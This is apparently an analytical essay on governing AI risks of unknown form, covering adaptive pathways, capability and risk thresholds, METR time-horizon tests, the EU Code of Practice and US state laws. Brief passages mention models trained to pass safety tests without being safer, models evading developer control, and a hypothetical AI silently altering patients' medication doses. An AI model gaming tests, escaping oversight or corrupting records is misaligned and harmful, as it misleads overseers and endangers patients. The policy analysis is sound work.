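In one example in the paper, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four other actions are available. Two of them would work for the whole century in every scenario. A third would work for about five more years, and the fourth would fail in only one scenario. A government might still choose the fourth if it was much cheaper, as long as the government could switch to another action in time.

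The best-known plan of this kind protects London from tidal floods. In 2012, the Environment Agency and its partners set out several pathways and a framework for switching between them (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100*, 2021).

Owners of flood walls, gates and pumping stations already maintain them in a way that leaves room for later changes, according to the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*. Upstream of the Thames Barrier, a set of gates that closes against very high tides, the walls must be raised. According to the agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, operators have to close the barrier more often as the sea rises, which leaves less time for maintenance and could make it less reliable. Higher walls would let them leave it open on more days.

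Planners could still improve the barrier, combine it with flood storage, build a new one, or build one with locks so that boats can pass during frequent closures. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* keeps all the replacement options available and moves the deadline for choosing one from 2050 to 2040.

The London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives a numerical trigger for raising the downstream walls. The trigger is based on the water level that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. When that level passes 5.24 metres above the national height datum, which is close to average sea level, builders will raise the walls by 0.3 or 0.6 metres, depending on the place, and add new defences at Gravesend.

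Under the higher climate scenario, the sea in the Thames Estuary could rise by up to 1.15 metres by 2100, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The London Climate Change Partnership (2021) says the plan's pathways could handle a rise of more than 4 metres. Londoners can therefore disagree about the climate forecast and still support the same work for the next few years.

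### A pathway for AI hacking tools

The same approach could guide a government's policy on models that help people break into computer systems. The figures in this sketch are invented.

| Step | What the government does | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Pays for hospital backups, requires reports of attacks, and passes a law that would let it limit access to some models | Nothing further |
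| Limited access | Allows only vetted defenders to use a model's strongest hacking functions | Testers find that a model can break into a copy of a hospital network, unaided, in 1 of 10 attempts |
| Emergency support | Sends repair crews and pays for faster software updates | Five hospitals lose their records in one month, whatever the cause |
| Relaxed access | Opens the functions to everyone | Hospitals fix serious flaws within a week, and no model that passes the test has broken into an updated copy |

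Limiting access also has a tipping point, because it stops working once an open-weight model can do the same things as the restricted models. The government should then put its money into defences, and ideally it would have started earlier. Having a law on access is like keeping the barrier options open. The law is little burden while nobody uses it, but a government without one might need a year to pass it.

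Adaptive planning is harder for AI than for the Thames, where the sea rises slowly and engineers agree on how to measure it. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets reviews every five years, which would be far too slow for AI. Unlike the sea, attackers look for ways around defences, and a developer might train a model to do well on a safety test without making it safer. A government would need to review the AI pathway every few months and change its tests often.

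### What two other exercises advised

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), applies similar ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The researchers use the term mainly for AI systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, which the researchers then checked and revised.

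One proposal sets out four principles for decision-makers. They should take the shift toward earlier AGI forecasts seriously, and they should not wait for experts to agree. They should prioritise investments that would be useful in many futures, such as technical staff, model testing and ways to track progress. They should also match the timing of each policy to its subject. Security measures should take effect when someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, because waiting for wide use would be too late. Help for workers can wait until job losses are observed, provided the government has already built the programmes. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts.

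Sarma and colleagues also suggest triggers for reconsidering a plan. Officials who had assumed slow progress should do so if AI systems could complete software projects that last several weeks or automated more than half of AI research. But the researchers warn against "trip wires" that start a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and many other milestones without dramatic changes in policy, and people disagree about what each milestone means.

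That describes the past fairly, but it also supports the opposite conclusion. Governments may have failed to respond to those milestones partly because nobody had agreed in advance what to do. A trigger that only starts a discussion can leave officials still without an agreed response. A sensible compromise would be to make cheap, reversible steps automatic, such as putting repair crews on call, and require a decision for expensive ones.

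Signposts can go out of date quickly. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that models had only a limited ability to carry out complex, security-relevant operations on their own. A few months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked European AI policy experts what they wanted and what they expected to get. The study used a policy Delphi, a version of the Delphi method that brings out disagreements instead of pushing the group toward one answer. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part in at least one of two rounds in mid-2024.

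In the first round, 81 percent of participants expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. While 86 percent thought that strong global institutions for governing AI by 2030 would be desirable, only 28 percent thought them likely. The researchers call this a gap between desirability and probability. It gives planners a good reason to test a policy in a future where the institutions they hope for are never created.

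The experts' clearest advice was about enforcement. When asked what would keep EU rules useful as AI changed, two-thirds gave the highest possible score to resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. Of the six options, powers to update the rules ranked second, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision before they have to comply fully, ranked last. In the second round, 80 percent opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation.

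Only two people from industry answered in the first round and one in the second, so the panel may have favoured regulation more than a broader group would have. But the advice on enforcement fits the sketch above, because the triggers will have no effect if no agency has staff to test models or call out repair crews.

Other governments run their own exercises. Canada's Privy Council Office, for example, co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The fact that governments run such exercises does not show that they lead to better decisions.

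### What scenario writers leave out

Critics usually complain that scenarios include only what their authors can imagine, and the British set is open to this complaint. In 2023, analysts discarded 19 of the 32 combinations before the experts voted, partly because they seemed implausible, and a surprising future might have seemed implausible too. In the 2026 set, even the lowest capability score assumes AI systems much better than today's. The Government Office for Science acknowledges other gaps. For example, the scenarios generally assume that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, although laws or public distrust could prevent this.

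Supporters can reply that a scenario can be useful even if it never happens. A hospital that practises for a ransomware attack will also cope better with a failed software update, because both cut off access to its records. Sarma and colleagues say experience suggests that planning for harder cases often produces tools that work in easier ones.

This reply works when an unforeseen harm strains the same parts of the system as the one rehearsed. But suppose an AI system changed the doses in patients' records over several months without anyone noticing. The hospital would still have its records, and the backups would contain the same wrong doses, so rehearsing for a loss of records would not have helped much.

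Planners can find some of these gaps by starting from the plan instead of the threat. Haasnoot and colleagues mention assumption-based planning, in which analysts list the assumptions a plan depends on and decide what to watch in case one fails. The hospital's list would include the assumption that its backups are correct. Analysts could see that this assumption might fail without imagining how an AI system would cause the failure, and could have staff compare a sample of records with paper copies. Analysts will still miss assumptions that nobody realises they are making.

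### When "robust" means doing little

Officials may also call a plan robust because it offends nobody. Suppose a team writes ten scenarios and AI causes serious harm in only two of them. Waiting is the best response in the other eight, so a minister could call it robust. Minimax regret prevents this, since one disastrous scenario is enough to give waiting a large regret. But the team can still leave the disastrous scenario out, or define "acceptable" so loosely that every policy passes.

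Sarma and colleagues recommend investing in expertise, evaluation, monitoring and international forums whatever the scenario. These investments would all help a government understand AI better, but none of them would stop an attack or restrict what a company does. They may look good in every future partly because they avoid the hard choices. The researchers also want security policies to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, which is more demanding.

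An adaptive plan can also become an excuse for delay, because it allows a government to promise firm action later. If the government did not act when a trigger was reached, it would lose the full 100 units as well as the 8 it had spent on readiness. If the chance of this were more than about 3.5 percent, the plan's average regret after an unforeseen attack would be above 13, and general defences would be the better choice.

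Governments can also fail to build general defences. If each policy had a one-in-ten chance of not being carried out, the largest average regrets would be almost equal, at 16.7 for the plan and 16.4 for defences. The choice between them may therefore depend less on AI than on which policy a particular government is more likely to carry out. A legislature can make the plan more likely to be carried out by setting aside the money in advance and naming the official who must act.

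### Joining forecasts to scenarios

Foresight and forecasting work better together, although some supporters of foresight describe it as an alternative to forecasting. A scenario can help a government decide what to prepare, but it may not show how soon the preparation must be ready. A forecast can give a date or a probability, but Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They suggest asking conditional questions. For example, a health ministry could ask how likely ten hospitals are to lose their records next year if it pays for backups, and how likely if it does not.

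A trigger turns part of a scenario into something people can forecast. "Attackers outpace defenders" is too vague to score, but a trigger such as "a model breaks into the test network in at least 1 of 10 attempts before next July" has a clear answer within a year. Officials can then see which forecasters to trust on the next question.

The forecast also helps with the budget. Suppose a permanent repair crew costs 6 units a year, while hiring one in a hurry costs 10 but is needed only if the trigger is reached. The permanent crew is cheaper on average if the chance of reaching the trigger that year is above 60 percent.

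Officials also need a forecast to decide where to put the trigger. Suppose they measure a model by the longest hacking task it can complete alone, in hours of a skilled person's time. They believe serious danger begins at 40 hours, and they need a year to prepare. If that length doubles every six months, they should start preparing at 10 hours. If it doubles every four months, they should start at 5, because a trigger at 10 hours would give them only eight months. The Thames trigger also depends on a forecast, since nobody can read a one-in-a-thousand water level directly from a gauge.

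A forecast of this kind covers only the indicator that people chose to watch. An unforeseen kind of attack might not depend on long hacking tasks, so the measure could stay at 3 hours while hospitals lost their records. The emergency step in the sketch therefore depends on hospitals losing records "whatever the cause". It would begin only after some of the damage was done, but nobody would have to predict how the damage would happen.

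## How thresholds deal with what is not yet known

All four views of how to act on an AI risk of unknown form rely on thresholds, though they would set them in different places. A forecaster who accepts the decision table should switch from waiting to the plan with triggers once the total probability of harm passes about 13 percent. People who favour resilience have to decide how many hospitals must lose their records before the government sends national repair crews. Supporters of precaution need a minimum standard of plausibility, and an adaptive plan cannot work without triggers.

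A company that has spent a year building a model wants to release it, and will be tempted to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies can guard against this by setting a threshold for acceptable risk in advance. They concede that this partly shifts the temptation to the risk estimate, because a company that knows the threshold has a reason to produce an estimate just below it.

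### Computing power, capability and estimated risk

Regulators and companies can set thresholds for AI in three kinds of units.

| Unit | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10^25 operations in training | Easy to measure, even in advance | A poor guide to what the model can do |
| Capability | The model can break into a copy of a hospital network unaided | Testers can check it | Leaves out how many people want to attack and how well others defend |
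| Estimated risk | Release adds more than $50 million a year to expected damage | Concerns the harm itself | Estimates are unreliable |

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should use such a threshold only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

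A fixed threshold for computing power goes out of date quickly. Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024. Even fourfold annual growth means a 64-fold increase in three years. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for advanced models assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. They want the European Commission to raise the threshold or to consider capability as well.

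The threshold can also miss dangerous models, because it counts only the computing power used for training. Kolt and colleagues point out that reasoning models have gained new abilities by using more computing power when answering questions.

Other industries often set thresholds directly in terms of risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

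Stirling's comparison of modelled and observed meltdown rates is a reason to be careful with this precedent, because a regulator can set a very strict legal limit and still depend on an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a model of how harm happens to work out what capability would push risk past that limit. They recommended that companies then base their everyday decisions on tests for that capability.

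Suppose, using invented figures, a company will not add more than $50 million a year to the expected damage from attacks on hospitals. Its analysts estimate that a model able to complete 10-hour hacking tasks would add $10 million, one able to complete 20-hour tasks $25 million, and one able to complete 40-hour tasks $60 million. The capability threshold therefore falls between 20 and 40 hours. If safeguards would halve the added damage, the company could release even the 40-hour model with them, since it would then add $30 million.

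The company no longer has to estimate damage each time it trains a model, but its threshold is only as accurate as the original estimates. If the true damage were three times as high, a 20-hour model would add $75 million, and the threshold should have been between 10 and 20 hours. People who later read only the number of hours could easily overlook how uncertain it was.

For this reason, Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They also thought companies were mostly asking whether a capability could cause great harm, without asking how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if few criminals have access to the model. They argued that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears most of it.

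Companies and regulators have since moved partly in this direction. In 2024, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published policies with capability thresholds, and regulators had not used such thresholds. By late 2025, Meta and xAI had also published safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, asks companies to define risk levels by capability and lets them add risk estimates.

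Deciding how much harm is acceptable, which Koessler and colleagues put first, seems to be the step that has advanced least. Murray and colleagues still criticised companies in 2025 for applying safeguards at capability thresholds without measuring the risk. Crossing a threshold also does not always stop a release. xAI's framework, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), allows that the expected benefits of release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

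### What the tests measure

A threshold can fail because it is set at the wrong level, because the test does not measure the capability people care about, because the capability passes the threshold before the next test, or because the harm comes by a route that no threshold covers.

The most prominent measure of AI capability shows how hard the testing problem is. This measure is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the system will succeed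 half the time. Task length here indicates how hard a task is for people, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

A threshold set in hours means very little unless it specifies the test, because a model's estimated time horizon depends a lot on which tasks the test includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. If a law had set the threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have been below it on the old test and above it on the new one. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different benchmark and a language model's guesses of how long people would need, puts GPT-5's horizon at about 14.5 hours.

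Real attacks also differ from test tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier work, so the test results could make a system look more dangerous than it is. But a criminal can try many times, so he may not need a success rate as high as 50 percent. Repeated attempts help only on tasks where a system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

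### When a company can't rule out that a model has crossed a line

Because tests are imperfect, a company will often be unsure whether its model has crossed a line. Suppose that safeguards cost C whether or not it has, and prevent a loss of L if it has. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the line, the safeguards prevent a loss of p × L on average. The company should therefore apply them when:

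p > C / L

If C is 1 and L is 100, the company should apply the safeguards whenever the probability is above 1 percent.

Precautionary activation means applying safeguards before tests show that a model is dangerous. When the burden of safeguards is small compared with the possible harm, waiting for those results would usually mean acting too late.

The rule can even justify safeguards for a model that passes its test. Suppose that experts put the probability at 20 percent before the test, and that the test catches nine out of ten models that have crossed the line and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the probability that it has crossed the line anyway is:

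(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) = 2.4 percent

That is still above 1 percent, so the company should apply the safeguards. A pass would be enough to go without them only if the test missed fewer than about 4 percent of the models that had crossed the line.

Precautionary activation is excessive when the safeguards themselves cause large losses. In the decision table, restricting release loses 30 units if no harm comes. If harm comes in the foreseen form, the loss is 35 units with the restriction and 100 without it. L is therefore 100 - (35 - 30) = 95, and the break-even probability is 30/95, or about 32 percent. So an official who says "we can't rule it out" has a good argument for checking users' identities, but a poor one for withholding the model from everyone.

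It is also excessive when the safeguards would not prevent much, because L includes only the loss they prevent. If criminals could download a similar model elsewhere, the safeguards might prevent only 10 of the 100 units, which would raise the break-even probability to 10 percent. L is also smaller if crossing a line does not always lead to harm. If harm followed in one case out of five, and the safeguards would then prevent all of it, L would be 20 and the break-even probability 5 percent.

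The rule gives almost no guidance for the worst outcomes. If L is a million times C, the company should act on a one-in-a-million chance, and no test can rule out a chance that small. Weitzman's result creates the same difficulty for cost-benefit analysis.

A company may also apply the rule honestly and reach an answer that is bad for everyone else, because it pays most of the cost of the safeguards but suffers only part of the harm. If it would bear 5 of the 100 units, perhaps through lawsuits and lost customers, its break-even probability is 20 percent, compared with 1 percent for society. This is a strong reason for governments to set the threshold, or at least to make companies pay for more of the damage.

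The rule so far assumes that L stays the same while the company gathers more evidence. Kolt and colleagues argue that delay can do far more damage when harm spreads through connected systems, because the harm multiplies while the cost of early action grows steadily. If a month's delay doubled L from 100 to 200, the break-even probability would fall from 1 to 0.5 percent. Kolt and colleagues suggest that officials should sometimes tighten safety standards in response to interim results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. This seems sensible for safeguards that officials can easily remove if the final results are reassuring.

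### Setting the alert ahead of the line

Even a perfect test goes out of date. Take again a line at 40-hour hacking tasks, with a length that doubles every four months, and suppose that a company tests every six months and needs two months to install safeguards. Capability can then grow for up to eight months between a reassuring test and the moment the safeguards are ready. Eight months is two doublings, or a fourfold increase, so the company should set its alert at 10 hours:

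40 / 2^((6 + 2) / 4) = 10

To see why, suppose the models score just under 10 hours and the company does nothing. At the next test, six months later, they score about 28 hours, and the company starts work. By the time it finishes, the models have reached 40 hours.

The doubling every four months is a trend across successive models, so a copy that someone has already downloaded does not improve at that rate on its own. But a released model can become more capable when people give it better tools or more computing power, and companies continually train new versions. A company that tests every new version before using it has a shorter gap to worry about.

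The doubling time of four months is close to METR's estimate for models released since 2023, but other reasonable choices give quite different alerts.

| Trend | Doubling time | Alert for a 40-hour line |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 17 hours |
| WeirdML | 4.8 months | 13 hours |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 11 hours |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 6 hours |

People disagree about which trend will continue. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the recent fast pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. A cautious company might still use the fastest trend, because an alert that comes too late could be much worse than one that comes too early.

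METR's measure has also reached its ceiling. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost all of them. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

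So this test can't show whether a model has reached 40 hours. It could still trigger an alert at 10 hours, which is another reason to set the alert well below the 40-hour threshold. Once a model scores above 16 hours, a company knows only that the model may already have reached 40, or may reach it within about five months on the four-month trend. The company should install the safeguards without waiting for a better test.

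Errors in the scores can make the alert come too early or too late. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths could lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, although anything from no change to a 60 percent reduction is possible. If a model's horizon is measured at 10 hours but is really 7, the alert comes about two months early. But the upper bound of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. To guard against an error of that size, a company would have to set its alert at about 4.4 hours.

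A margin costs money because the safeguards are ready before anyone needs them. If a model scores exactly 10 hours and the company starts work at once, the safeguards will be ready six months before capability reaches 40 hours. Lowering the alert to 4.4 hours would make them ready almost five months earlier still. More frequent tests would reduce this waste. With tests every two months, the company could wait until a model scores 20 hours, but METR's current tasks can't reliably measure a score that high.

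### The EU's Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed official attempt to combine these ideas. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to meet their duties under the AI Act, or show compliance another way. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond existing industry practice.

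The Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each of these, a company must define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than anything the model has reached. The company must also describe the safeguards each tier would require. Sample wording from METR describes an unacceptable tier for cyber offence as one where a model can carry out attacks autonomously.

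The chapter also has a procedure for risks that are not on the list. A company starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It compiles possible risks of each type from research, forecasts, reports of incidents and near misses, and information from the EU's AI Office. It then examines where each risk comes from and whether it is systemic. Among other things, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and able to spread widely. The company must also write scenarios for each risk it identifies and include open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour.

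This procedure would probably catch an unlisted risk that someone has already described, such as a concentration of economic power. It is less likely to catch one that nobody has thought of, although open-ended tests and reports of near misses could help. Companies can also skip some of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To claim this, a company must foresee no materially different risk scenario and find no higher scores on the relevant benchmarks. This saves a lot of duplicated testing, but the company's scenarios cannot include a form of harm it has not foreseen.

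Before going ahead with a model, a company must judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must include a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability, for tests that miss some of what a model can do, and for users who get around the safeguards. The chapter does not give a number for the margin, so one company could set its alert at 10 hours and another at 30. The company must also state the conditions under which its argument for going ahead would no longer hold. These conditions work much like signposts in an adaptive plan.

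Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires a company to forecast, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions and how uncertain they are. The forecast should give the AI Office some warning, and makes it harder for the company to claim later that a capability took it by surprise.

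This duty is only to forecast when a capability will arrive, which is usually the easiest of the unknowns to predict. Companies must deal with the other unknowns separately, by writing the scenarios described above and estimating the likelihood and severity of harm from each risk. Those estimates can be labels such as "moderate" instead of numbers. The duty applies only to risks with tiers, so it may not apply to an unlisted risk, for which companies can use other criteria if tiers are not suitable.

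The taskforce of companies that have signed the Code discussed these forecasts at its third meeting, in March 2026. According to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, an account from the digital policy project CADE, participants considered combining different companies' estimates into an overall view of the industry.

A combined forecast could correct for one company's optimism, but an average would be the wrong figure for deciding when defences must be ready, because hospitals need to prepare for whichever company reaches a new tier first. Suppose three companies put their chances of reaching that tier within a year at 20, 30 and 40 percent. The average is 30 percent, but if their progress were independent, the chance that at least one would get there would be about 66 percent. Companies use similar methods and hardware, so their progress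 is probably linked, and the true figure would lie between 40 and 66 percent.

### Foreseeable risk in California and New York

The AI Act defines systemic risk partly in terms of "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, a definition that Kolt and colleagues criticise as too narrow. The corresponding American definitions are even narrower.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain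 crimes without meaningful human oversight.

The definition could therefore exclude foreseeable harms. It could exclude a ransomware gang's attack on hospitals if the gang directs the model closely, because people are overseeing the attack. It could also exclude a hundred separate attacks that do $50 million of damage each, because no single incident reaches $1 billion.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways, either through weapons of the same four kinds or through conduct by a model that involved no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it. In this version, the foreseeability test applied to other people's behaviour. If another person inflicted the harm, it would count against the developer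 only if that person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable" as a probable consequence of what the developer did and other conditions were met. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law.

Narrow definitions let a company tell fairly easily what it has to assess. Under the EU's broader approach, it could put a great deal of effort into risks that never matter. But a list of routes to harm can miss harm whose form is not yet known. Legislators could drop the requirement that harm follow a listed route and keep the high thresholds for deaths and damage, which restrict the law to serious cases.

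### Designing thresholds for known unknowns

A safety margin helps only if testers are measuring something relevant to the harm. Other design choices can protect against mistakes in the threshold or harm that it does not cover.

One approach is to give every safety finding an expiry date. On the assumptions used earlier, a score of 5 hours leaves 12 months before capability reaches 40 hours, and installing safeguards takes two months, so the finding should expire after 10 months. A finding based on a score of 10 hours should expire after six months, and one based on 20 hours after two. Under the EU chapter, companies must generally update their reports on their most capable models every six months and review their whole framework at least once a year. Its lead drafters suggested emergency updates to the chapter itself in rare cases, and otherwise a review perhaps every two years, during which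 capability would grow 64-fold if it doubled every four months.

Frequent reviews take up the time of scarce experts. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests, so testing every two months would occupy a team for about half the working year. The rule must also specify what happens if a review is late. If the safeguards take effect automatically, the delay can keep a harmless product from its users, but if they don't, a company can avoid them by working slowly.

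Thresholds can also use several indicators instead of one. The Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability tests with safety benchmarks. To save money, the framework would apply the more rigorous safety tests only to some models. That is reasonable, but if capability results decided which models got those tests, a model with an unnoticed ability might not be given them.

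Using more indicators also produces more false alarms. Suppose a company watches five indicators, each of which would catch a dangerous model 60 percent of the time and raise a false alarm about a safe one 5 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and any one indicator is enough to start a response, the company would catch about 99 percent of dangerous models but also respond to about 23 percent of safe ones. In practice the gain in detection would be smaller, because tests often miss the same things. For example, five versions of a hacking test would all miss a model that persuades employees to give up their passwords.

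For harm that nobody has thought to test for, a government can use a catch-all trigger based on incidents. In the adaptive plan sketched earlier, for example, repair crews set out if five hospitals lost their records in a month, whatever the cause. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures, and the experts rated incident reporting and the sharing of security information as the most effective. Between 70 and 91 percent agreed that these would work, depending on the type of risk.

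Under the EU chapter, a company that learns its model was involved in a serious incident must report it within two days if it caused serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days if it was a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 days if someone died. A company may never learn that its model was involved if a criminal used a downloaded copy, so a government also needs reports from the hospitals. The signatories' taskforce returned to the subject in July 2026, when the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

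A catch-all trigger starts a response only after some people have been harmed, and it can also go off for ordinary reasons. If an average of two hospitals a month lose their records, independently of one another, a trigger set at five hospitals in a month has about a 48 percent chance of going off at least once in a year without any unusual attack. Raising the trigger to seven cuts that chance to about 5 percent, but the government would then respond to a real attack only after it had hit more hospitals. The lower trigger is probably better for putting repair crews on call, and the higher one for limiting access to a model.

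Finally, a company or government can authorize someone to act on a danger that is not on any list. The EU chapter suggests that companies make a senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, responsible for supporting and monitoring their management of systemic risk. This person must not also run research or product development. Anthropic, for example, has a Responsible Scaling Officer. But the chapter does not give the executive personal power to stop a release, which an unlisted danger might require.

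The officer could use this power to halt a useful product because of a false alarm, or could hesitate to use it because the people who want the release also decide her pay. A company can reduce both problems by letting her order a two-week pause without proof, after which the board has to renew it or explain in writing to the regulator why it did not. If a two-week pause costs 1 unit and could prevent a loss of 100, then under the C/L rule she should order one whenever she thinks the chance of preventing that loss is above 1 percent. Most of her pauses would then be unnecessary, and the board would have to accept that without punishing her.

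## Have forecasts of AI progress and harm been accurate enough to act on?

A company relies on a forecast when it sets its alert at 10-hour tasks because it expects capability to double every four months. So does a government that pays for hospital backups because it thinks attacks will become more common. By late 2026, people could check quite a few forecasts of AI capability against what had happened, but far fewer forecasts of harm and hardly any of the form that harm would take.

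### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Nobody can check this without a lot of forecasts. The Brier score is a measure of error for a single one. It is the square of the difference between the probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

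Brier score = (p − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance in 2022, and domain experts had given it 8.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Their Brier scores are:

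superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both did much worse than a guess of 50 percent would have. But one bad score doesn't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, because about one in 43 of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 2.3 percent should happen.

### Panels that expected slower progress

The Olympiad was one of several such surprises. The forecasts come from the 2022 tournament whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred. The first three are scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

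| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But the results were linked, because a better training method could raise every score, so together they were closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

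The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both expected far too much of green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. So the superforecasters were not sceptical about all new technology.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The group median was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't beat the rule either. An official who wants to predict next year's test scores could reasonably start by extending the current trend.

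The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk, with all correlations close to zero. The short-run results so far therefore don't show whether to believe the experts' 3 percent estimate for extinction or the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. A weak link could still appear when more questions close in 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented that the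 set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had together solved three, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest.

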